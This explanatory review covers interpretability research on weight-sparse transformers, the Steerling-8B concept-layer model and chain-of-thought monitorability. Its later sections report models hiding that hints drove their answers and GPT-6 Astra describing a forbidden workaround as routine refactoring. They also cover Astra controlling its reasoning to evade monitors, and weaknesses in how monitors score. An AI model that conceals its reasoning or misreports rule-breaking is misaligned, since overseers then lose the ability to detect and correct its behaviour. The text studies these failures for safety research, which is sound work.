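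Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could then succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule also works when both people have the same gender, and the original model was right 81% of the time on such sentences. Of 100 searches, 77 produced a circuit that met the target on the opposite-gender sentences, but many of these circuits followed the second rule, which made them a poor guide to the model's behaviour on same-gender sentences.

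Drori thinks the fault lies in how the circuits were found, not in sparse training. He also deleted pieces by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing the pieces at their averages, but those circuits may have been less faithful. Gao and colleagues' circuits often fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace the activity of each supposedly irrelevant piece with its activity on other inputs. The reply to Drori proposes letting an adversary choose which discarded pieces to switch off and which to leave on, since a faithful circuit should keep working whatever the adversary chooses.

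I trust the bracket explanation more than the 16-fold figure because the explanation led to a surprising prediction that turned out to be true of the complete model, while the figure compares the sizes of circuits that may not all be faithful.

### One weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to study the model without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They removed one weight, found the text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave it to another language model. That model proposed up to 100 rules, written as small programs, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

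To test a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. The share of the damage that this repaired is

recovery = (loss without the weight − loss with the rule) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

For example, if removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and switching it back on only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 90%. In a second test, the researchers switched the weight on everywhere except where the rule applied, which should repair very little. A rule passed if the first test repaired at least 75% of the damage and the second at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that covers everything repairs all the damage without explaining anything. The researchers then repeated the tests on ten new pieces of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably.

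| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparsity clearly helped. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule.

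A label for a whole neuron can be too simple. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, but its incoming weights have separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered", partly because some of its weights suppress it for similar verbs such as "thought".

Even so, 85% of the working weights in the best model have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that weights set to zero need no explanation, so most of the model's parameters are explained in that sense, but those weights contribute nothing to the model's output. The method may miss some readable weights because its rules use only nearby tokens. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so even a complete set of rules wouldn't show how the model reached an answer.

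### Bridges to ordinary models

Because dense models need so much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain them. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one and connected the two with bridges, small networks that translate the activity of one model into that of the other at each stage. Training rewarded accurate translation and also rewarded combined models, which ran the first part of one model and the rest of the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model alone.

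If this works, researchers can find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. They tried this with a channel that classifies quotation marks. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double mark, then applied the translated version of a change that would make the sparse model treat that mark as a single one. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon also moved the dense model's answer in the expected direction, but less strongly.

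These promising results, from two easy tasks and channels that the researchers picked by hand, show that the bridge can find activity in the dense model that affects its answer. The dense model could still compute that activity differently from its sparse partner, as with the readable substitutes for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A stronger test would be to predict an unexpected failure from the sparse model's circuit and look for it in the dense partner, as the team did with long lists in models that had no bridges.

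A sparse model that imitated everything a very capable model does would take far too much computing. Gao and colleagues suggest covering only an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take less, but researchers would have to know which inputs to include, and the most worrying behaviour may occur on inputs nobody thought of.

### Larger models and sparser activity

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used the same kind of training on models with about 416 million parameters. They removed between 25% and 90% of the weights, far fewer than OpenAI did in its sparsest models. At 75%, the level they examined most closely, about 100 million weights remained. That is above the range where OpenAI had trouble, but these are not more capable general models, because they only had to learn nine artificial kinds of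 step in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs.

It was also hard to tell whether a dense and a sparse model used the same circuit. The two seemed to share most of their important attention heads when the program broke ties between equally important heads in a fixed order, but the overlap fell sharply when it broke them at random. When Sheng and Fu compared connections instead of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to chance level.

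Some of Sheng and Fu's tasks combined two rules of logic. The circuits for these tasks contained components that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. When Sheng and Fu removed these extra components from a sparse model, it did worse on the combined tasks but still did well on the single-rule tasks. Understanding how a model performs two simple steps may therefore not explain how it combines them.

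Limiting activity instead of connections may take less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. To test whether the neurons were readable, they had a language model describe each neuron from examples and then guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% for those of a dense model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50% for random guessing.

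The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as that dense model. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and found that the loss roughly followed

L = 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the relative width of the MLPs and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLPs about 2.3 times wider cancels this out. If the formula held for large models, readable neurons would be fairly cheap, but nobody has shown that it does.

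These models also allow a rare test of tools for explaining finished models, because the real units are known in advance. Korznikov and colleagues set up a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder with the right number of features. The average similarity between each real neuron's output and the closest feature was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 would be a perfect match. The features were related to the real units but didn't match them accurately.

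Readable neurons are only part of an explanation. Korznikov and colleagues found circuits for 15 further story prompts, and 14 of the circuits needed at most 50 neurons to reproduce the model's prediction. But each circuit explains a single prediction and includes only MLP neurons, so attention remains unexplained. Drori's objection also applies, because they found the circuits by setting other neurons to zero.

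### From easy tasks to hard ones

leogao's (2025) *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* announced OpenAI's work on the Alignment Forum. In a comment on the post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could reach larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

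The 20 tasks are too simple to settle his question, because each has two possible answers and depends on a cue that a programmer could point to. Even among these tasks, some circuits are much harder to trace than others. The main components for closing a quotation have 41 connections to the rest of the model. For counting brackets, in a different sparse model, the number is about 1,500 if we include the components that the team left out of the diagram. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, so people may need AI systems to make sense of them. They also accept that some abilities may have no simple description.

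Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models learn similar things. Mostly the same tokens are hard to predict for both kinds, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different starting weights. But the sparse models are too weak to do research-level mathematics or a day's programming, so researchers can't use them to find circuits that do either. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

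Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of readable models that are as capable as GPT-3. This would be a great advance for research, because GPT-3 can do many things that nobody has explained. But such a model would need 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute and would be only about as useful as GPT-3, which made basic errors such as treating grape juice as fatal.

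## Can a layer of named concepts explain a language model without weakening it?

Weight-sparse training restricts every layer of a model, so the model needs far more compute to train and run. A less compute-intensive approach leaves most of the network alone and adds one concept layer near the end, which converts the model's information into scores on named concepts before the model produces an answer. A reader can then see which concepts contributed to the answer, even if the earlier layers remain unreadable.

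### Concept bottlenecks

Researchers first tried this with pictures. Koh and colleagues gave the method its name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), where one task was to judge the severity of a patient's arthritis. The first part of their model, g, turns an X-ray x into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs". The second part, f, sees only those scores, so

prediction = f(g(x)).

A doctor who notices that the model has reported bone spurs where there are none can correct the score and get a new prediction.

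These models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. But doctors already know many of the signs of arthritis, and a poorer list of concepts would reduce accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have identical scores on every listed concept, but 70 have severe arthritis and 30 have a mild form. Since f receives the same scores for all 100, it must give them all the same answer, which can be right for at most 70. An ordinary network could do better by using something in the X-rays that isn't on the list.

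A model can also make up for a poor list in a way that spoils the explanation. Koh and colleagues favoured training both parts together, by minimising

error on the task + λ × error on the concepts.

If λ is small, training can distort the concept scores to improve the final answer. For example, g might score bone spurs at 0.95 when the disease is severe and 0.85 when it is mild. Both scores mean "present", so a reader sees the same explanation for both patients, while f uses the difference to tell them apart. This is called leakage because the score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Training f separately on the true concept labels stops it from learning to use these differences, but the model then loses accuracy whenever the list of concepts is incomplete.

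*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post-hoc methods to find which input features the concept scores responded to, and those features didn't correspond to anything meaningful. A score labelled "wing colour" might not depend on the wing. Post-hoc methods have their own faults, but researchers clearly need to test whether a score measures the concept it is named after.

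### Labelling a trillion tokens

Early methods of this kind required someone to label the concepts in every picture. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), researchers later avoided this labeling by using models trained to match pictures with text. Language has a further difficulty, because no expert could list everything that helps predict a missing word.

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be readable, generated its list of concepts automatically. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting model, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. An existing language model first tagged each of 44 million short passages with phrases such as "missing pet". A program then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, nearly all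 of them topics. A smaller model then labelled each passage of the training text, which totalled more than a trillion tokens, with these concepts.

To test the names, Guide Labs showed nine annotators the words most strongly associated with a concept, but not its name. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of their ratings and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test, with 34 concepts, annotators gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit with the words, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. So the names are reasonable, at least for those 34. The labels on individual passages are rougher. Another language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

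### An exact sum

Steerling-8B has 32 ordinary layers, which produce a list of numbers h for each position in the text. The concept layer splits this list into three parts:

h = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The known concepts are the 33,732 that have names. The roughly 101,000 discovered concepts are patterns the model learns on its own during training, because the named list is incomplete. The residual is whatever remains.

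Each known concept i has a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a fixed pattern Kᵢ. A language model's last step only multiplies its activity by a table of weights, so the concept adds exactly

kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y)

to the score of token y, where W_y is that token's row in the table. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at a time, which keeps the list short enough to read.

As an invented example, suppose the model has to complete "7 × 8 =". The concept "multiplication" has a strength of 0.8 and a match of 2.5 with the token "56", so it contributes 2.0. "School exercises" has a strength of 0.5 and a match of 2.0, so it contributes 1.0. The other parts of the score, and the score of a wrong answer, might be as follows:

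| Token | Known | Discovered | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 54 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 3.0 |

Named concepts contribute 75% of the score for "56", but they add just as much to the score for "54", and the model chooses between tokens by comparing their scores. "56" scores 1.0 higher than "54", which makes it about 2.7 times as likely, and the whole 1.0 difference comes from the unnamed parts. Topics are especially likely to cause this problem, because a topic raises the score of every word that fits it, including wrong ones.

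Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores in Steerling-8B. This figure combines known and discovered concepts. The same calculation for "56" would give 90%, and it would still give 90% if the discovered concepts contributed 3.0 and the known ones only 0.6. The calculation also ignores plus and minus signs. If known concepts contributed +3.0, discovered ones −3.0 and the residual +0.6, the figure would be 91%, even though the concepts would cancel out and the whole score would come from the residual.

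In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs claims that the model has learned thousands of concepts that nobody trained it to acquire. If so, part of the discovered share may also be readable. But people have to name these concepts after training, for instance from the words each one promotes, and they can misname them, as they do with sparse-autoencoder features.

In a published example, someone asked the model, "Should I put all my savings into one stock?", and it recommended spreading the risk. The concepts that contributed most to the highlighted part of its answer were "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading". These describe the subject accurately, but a reader could have guessed them from the answer, and they don't explain why the model advised against putting everything into one stock rather than in favor of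 it.

The list also doesn't show how the 32 layers below determined which concepts were active. If someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept layer might show "Texas" and "state capitals" as concepts that contributed to the answer "Austin", but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. Guide Labs accepts this limit and says it doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

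Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the answer by comparing the word with a marker that means "hidden". This marker suits the model better than a blank or a random word because Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, so its training included many of them. However, the method blends the marker gradually into the real word and adds up the effects along the way, and ordinary training doesn't include such blends.

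The last kind retrieves training passages that resemble the answer. Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes this as tracing the training data that "drove the output". The technical report claims only that the method measures similarity, not that the passages influenced the answer.

### What the layer costs

To measure the cost, Guide Labs trained models with and without a concept layer in two designs, the usual kind that predicts the next token and the diffusion kind. This gave four families. For each computing budget C, the researchers estimated the lowest loss L that a family could reach, then fitted

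L = a × C^α.

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as compute increases. For next-token models, α was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it. Guide Labs concludes that readability weakens a model by a small amount that stays fixed as the model scales.

The difference between the exponents compounds as computing increases. At these exponents, a thousandfold increase would lower the loss of the models with a concept layer by an extra 7% in the next-token design and 12% in the diffusion design. This is probably because the layer took up too much of the smallest models, an explanation Guide Labs also gives. The layer held about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the small models started with unusually high loss and had more to gain from growth. That explanation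 is more likely than the literal reading of the exponents, in which the concept layer would eventually make models better at predicting text.

The computing budgets for models with and without the concept layer overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, a factor of ten. Guide Labs describes the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude, but that includes Steerling-8B, which used 760 times as much computing as the top of the overlap and has no matching model without the layer. The small models show no sign that the loss in performance from the layer grows with computing, but they are weak evidence about models trained with hundreds of times more.

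The researchers also used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. They predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the trend. The gap may have causes other than the concept layer. Late in training, for example, the program hid so many words that the model's scores on some tests fell, and the researchers had to train it on another 150 billion tokens to correct the problem.

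Guide Labs compared its model with other companies' models on seven standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, on which guessing would score 25%, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. All scores are percentages, and the column for the five non-mathematical tests shows the average of the published scores.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Five non-mathematical tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
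| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 61.8 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 64.0 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 64.3 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 70.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 71.1 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the six other models' average of 57.8, close to the 10% gap that Guide Labs claims, and 23% below the best of them. The others used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so some gap is to be expected. Steerling-8B beats two of them overall, but only because of its mathematics scores. Guide Labs emphasised mathematics in the final stage of training, which raised the model's GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4.

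These models differ in data and design as well as computing, so the table can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. It shows that a model with such a layer can roughly match ordinary models from a few years ago. That level is still well below what hard tasks require. Steerling-8B solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises.

One experiment did find a large loss in performance. Guide Labs trained a smaller model without the residual, so that it had to express everything through known and discovered concepts. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Guide Labs kept the residual for this reason. The concept layer weakens the model so little partly because the model doesn't have to put everything into concepts.

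### Do the concepts control the output?

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an AI platform that runs on Steerling-8B and presented it as an alternative to black boxes. Outsiders can check the company's claims because it released the model's weights. About a week after the release, Morishige, an engineer at Classmethod, had the model running on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia (*Can You See What's Inside?*, 2026), though running a model is much easier than testing whether its explanations are true.

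One useful test is to change a concept, which is called steering, and see how the model's answer changes. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes steering as a way to correct harmful answers. In its main example, the model gives instructions for making explosives, and the remedy is to find and suppress the concepts behind the answer.

Guide Labs' own tests of steering gave more modest results. The company picked 72 concepts at random and had another language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, separately for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. Before special training, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. Some rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them.

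The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised its scores to 1.25 and 1.06. On a combined measure that penalises a low score on either count, steering reached 1.15, while prompting reached 1.16 without the extra training. Success after such training is also weak evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour, because a model can learn to respond to an inserted signal that it did not rely on before.

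Another weakness of suppression as a test is that it directly lowers the scores of words associated with a concept, such as "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin" for a publishing concept, as well as pushing the model's activity away from the concept. Banning such words would remove the topic from the text whether or not the concept caused the model to write about it.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) comes closest to an independent test. It tested whether methods that act on a model's internal activity can correct errors in Steerling-8B and in an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Steerling-8B, the method was to replace the predicted concept scores with chosen values. The paper concludes that such methods can't correct errors even when the model represents the relevant information almost perfectly. This is evidence that finding the right concept is not enough to fix an answer. However,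 the paper describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, when only about 8% are, so someone should repeat the test with a clearer picture of what the concepts cover.

### Training on the explanation

Soon after the release, a short post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised a more basic objection. Steerling-8B is trained to produce concept scores that match the labels. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", meaning training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Such training could make the model look readable even if the concepts in its explanations had no effect on its decisions.

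Guide Labs doesn't answer this post directly, but it sets out five conditions that an explanation has to meet:

- The concepts belong to the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation predicts what will happen when someone changes a concept.
- The model has met that kind of change in training.
- The concepts' names describe them accurately.
- The concepts account for a large enough share of the output.

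The first three conditions are about causes, and the last two are about whether people can trust what they read. The reply to the objection is that the concept layer meets the first three by design. For example, if a concept adds 1.2 to a token's score, setting its strength to zero lowers the score by exactly 1.2.

This is true only if the residual stays as it was. In normal use, the residual is h minus the concepts, so the three parts always add up to h. If the model had given that concept a strength of zero, the residual would have made up the missing 1.2 and the token's score would have been the same. The residual in effect restores the direct path from h to the output, which Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes as removed. With the residual present, the concept scores describe the output without determining it, so the objection is at least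 partly right.

A fairly simple remedy is to remove the residual after training. During training, the program randomly deleted parts of the residual so that the model would learn not to depend on it. Guide Labs reports that removing all of it from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. Every output would then depend on the concept scores, though many of these would belong to discovered concepts. This result is compatible with the large loss in the model trained without a residual from the start, because the residual may mostly help a model to learn and matter less afterward.

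Removing the residual wouldn't prevent leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept whose score also carries hidden information about gender. The arithmetic would correctly predict the effect of changing the score, but someone who read the label "sports" would miss part of what the model was using. To discourage this, the program often replaced the model's own concept scores with the true labels during training, so that later steps couldn't rely on information hidden in the scores. By the end of training, however, the model had to use its own scores, because users don't supply labels.

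None of the technical report's four readability measures directly tests for leakage. One rates how well the words a concept promotes fit its name, and Steerling-8B scores 3.77 out of 5. But the "sports" concept could promote only sporting words and still convey gender through small differences in its strength. A better test would be to try predicting gender from the "sports" score among passages with the same sports content.

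The other part of the objection, that training might teach a model to hide its reasons, seems less serious for Steerling-8B. The labels describe what a passage is about, and training doesn't reward the model for concealing that a passage is about tennis. The danger would be greater if Guide Labs carried out its proposal to reward models for using some concepts and not others when they make decisions. A model penalized for activating "deception" could stop deceiving people, or it could represent deception in the residual or an unnamed concept, and the readable list would look the same in both cases.

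### Why one method is cheap and the other expensive

OpenAI's large cost and Guide Labs' small one don't contradict each other, because the two companies made different amounts of the network readable.

OpenAI restricted the connections in every layer, which let its researchers follow a simple computation, such as closing a quotation, from beginning to end. Guide Labs added a layer that holds 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and did not restrict the design of the layers below it. Those layers can still mix features in superposition, so the added layer explains only the model's last step, as in a prototype network.

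The OpenAI explanations cover very little behaviour, but researchers used the one for bracket counting to predict mistakes nobody had seen. Everything Steerling-8B writes comes with a concept list, but Guide Labs hasn't reported a comparable prediction, or a test of whether people who read the lists can guess what the model will do with new prompts. Its human study tested only whether the names fitted the words.

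Whether Steerling-8B moves the frontier of usefulness and explainability therefore depends on what testers accept as an explanation. If an exact list of contributing topics is enough, Steerling-8B is far more explainable than an ordinary model and performs modestly worse. If an explanation must also help people predict the model's answers in new cases, we don't know how explainable it is. Forward simulation could measure this by asking two groups to make such predictions, one that sees the concept lists and one that sees only the model's past answers.

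## Do models that reason in words explain themselves?

Removing connections from a language model or adding a concept layer makes it less capable for the compute it uses. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, looked like an exception because writing out the steps also makes a model better at hard problems. Companies developed it to improve performance. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, got its first convincing results in mid-2023.

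The gain was large. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' text prediction with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same prediction loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Better text prediction can't explain that difference. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, though that training may have improved o1 in other ways too.

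### Why the steps had to pass through text

A transformer, the design behind most language models, sends each token up through a stack of layers. While processing a token, it can use what it computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token.

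Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that the most capable models have about 100 layers. Suppose each layer does one step of a calculation, and each step needs the result of the one before. A model with D layers then needs at least

S / D

passes to finish S steps. For 1,000 steps and 100 layers, that means ten passes, with at least nine intermediate results written down in between. Real layers aren't this tidy, and the limit doesn't apply to work that a model can do in parallel, such as checking 1,000 words for spelling mistakes. But a long plan, in which each move depends on the last, should leave a written record.

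In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued from this limit that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They added that it often does so on easier tasks too, even when it doesn't need to. Someone who reads the text can therefore sometimes catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it.

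They called this opportunity fragile because several ordinary changes could end it. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so the text could drift into a shorthand that works just as well but that people can't read. If developers also graded the reasoning, a model could learn to write reasoning that looks good without changing its behaviour. New designs might let a model carry results forward without writing them down. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers saw "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist".

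### What the text leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. It computed the answer's approximate size and its last digit by separate routes, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. Haiku gave this explanation after answering, and reasoning written beforehand might have been more accurate.

Anthropic tested that kind of reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers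 also trained a model on questions that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tests it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that a chain of thought is not a complete explanation. Someone who read the reasoning would usually have found an argument for answer A and no sign that the model would have chosen differently if the professor had preferred B. The reasoning was easy to follow, but it was unfaithful and a poor basis for predicting the model's answers in new cases.

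A chain of thought can still reveal particular facts about a model's behaviour, and monitorability is how well a reader can infer such facts from it. Following a hint takes so little calculation that the model doesn't need to write about it. Breaking into a computer system can take hundreds of steps that depend on earlier ones, so the model may need to write some of them down. A reader who finds the plan for a break-in has learned something important, even if the text omits most of what happened inside the model.

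It has already been useful outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led his organisation's investigation, wrote that a lack of written reasoning "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

### Measuring monitorability

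OpenAI developed a set of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025. A monitor model reads a record of another model doing a task, then answers a question about what that model did. Some questions ask whether a hint changed the first model's answer, as in Anthropic's experiments. Others ask which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a programming task.

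The score is

true positive rate × true negative rate.

Suppose a hint influenced 100 answers and left another 100 unaffected. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer would score 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags answers by coin toss would score about 0.25.

Even 0.72 could be a poor score in practice, because serious misbehaviour is rare. If 1,000 runs in a million were bad, this monitor would catch 800 of them and raise 99,900 false alarms.

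OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Monitorability generally rose with the length of the chain of thought, probably because a longer text gives a model more chances to mention what matters. But in Anthropic's hint experiments, unfaithful chains were longer on average than faithful ones, perhaps because a model has to write more to justify an answer it took from a hint.

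The December tests also found that reinforcement learning had not made OpenAI's models much harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. A month later, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) so that outsiders could run the tests.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at almost every kind of task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could read its reasoning.

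Most of the decrease came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains more often. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length from the two models, the gap narrowed, and on several tests it largely closed.

When OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought still gave reasons that seemed independent of it, much as in Anthropic's hint experiments. On a programming test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as routine reorganisation of the code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a rule. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

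Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol. On the health questions, for example, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the patient's opinion. But monitors that saw everything, including the reasoning, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing any steps. The second, which OpenAI also measured, is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like.

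| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Human time for maths problems the model solves half the time without written steps (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Follows such instructions in chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. Its chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, but its answer was correct. That chain of thought doesn't show how Astra arrived at the name.

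The example required only recall. OpenAI found that Astra couldn't hide its working from monitors on maths problems that it needs written steps to solve. The argument from serial computation therefore still holds for long enough calculations, but Astra can do much more than Sol before it needs written steps. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9 minutes. AISI also had limited time and didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

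Most of the text that Astra does write is still readable. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning, though someone who knew the context would probably understand some of them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks from inside the company, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This is encouraging, but monitors are generally worse at reading Astra, so some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions would be visible without any reasoning, so the doubt mostly concerns subtler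 failures, such as deliberately doing a job badly.

### Why the reasoning became less informative

OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly train Astra to produce reasoning that graders would like. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which did not happen with earlier models, and OpenAI cannot fully explain why. It rose alongside the ability to answer without written steps.

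In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write, using both as rough stand-ins for monitorability. Models that predict text better can do more without writing, and some changes to a model's design also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

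This is a more direct conflict between usefulness and explainability than most of the 2025 warnings described. A company can decide not to grade a model's reasoning, but it can hardly avoid making the model better at predicting text, because nearly everything else the model does depends on that. Reinforcement learning may be easier to change, since its effect varies. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on problems with checkable answers made reasoning easier to monitor as a by-product.

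Other companies' models seem to be moving in the same direction as Astra. IT之家 reports that Kaplan accepts that stronger models can reason more without writing it down. He also disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought better than earlier models do.

### Reasoning in internal loops

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information cited an anonymous source who said OpenAI had built the model with "recurrent depth", a design also called a looped transformer. In such a model, the output of a group of layers goes back into the same layers before the model writes a token. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers, and researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

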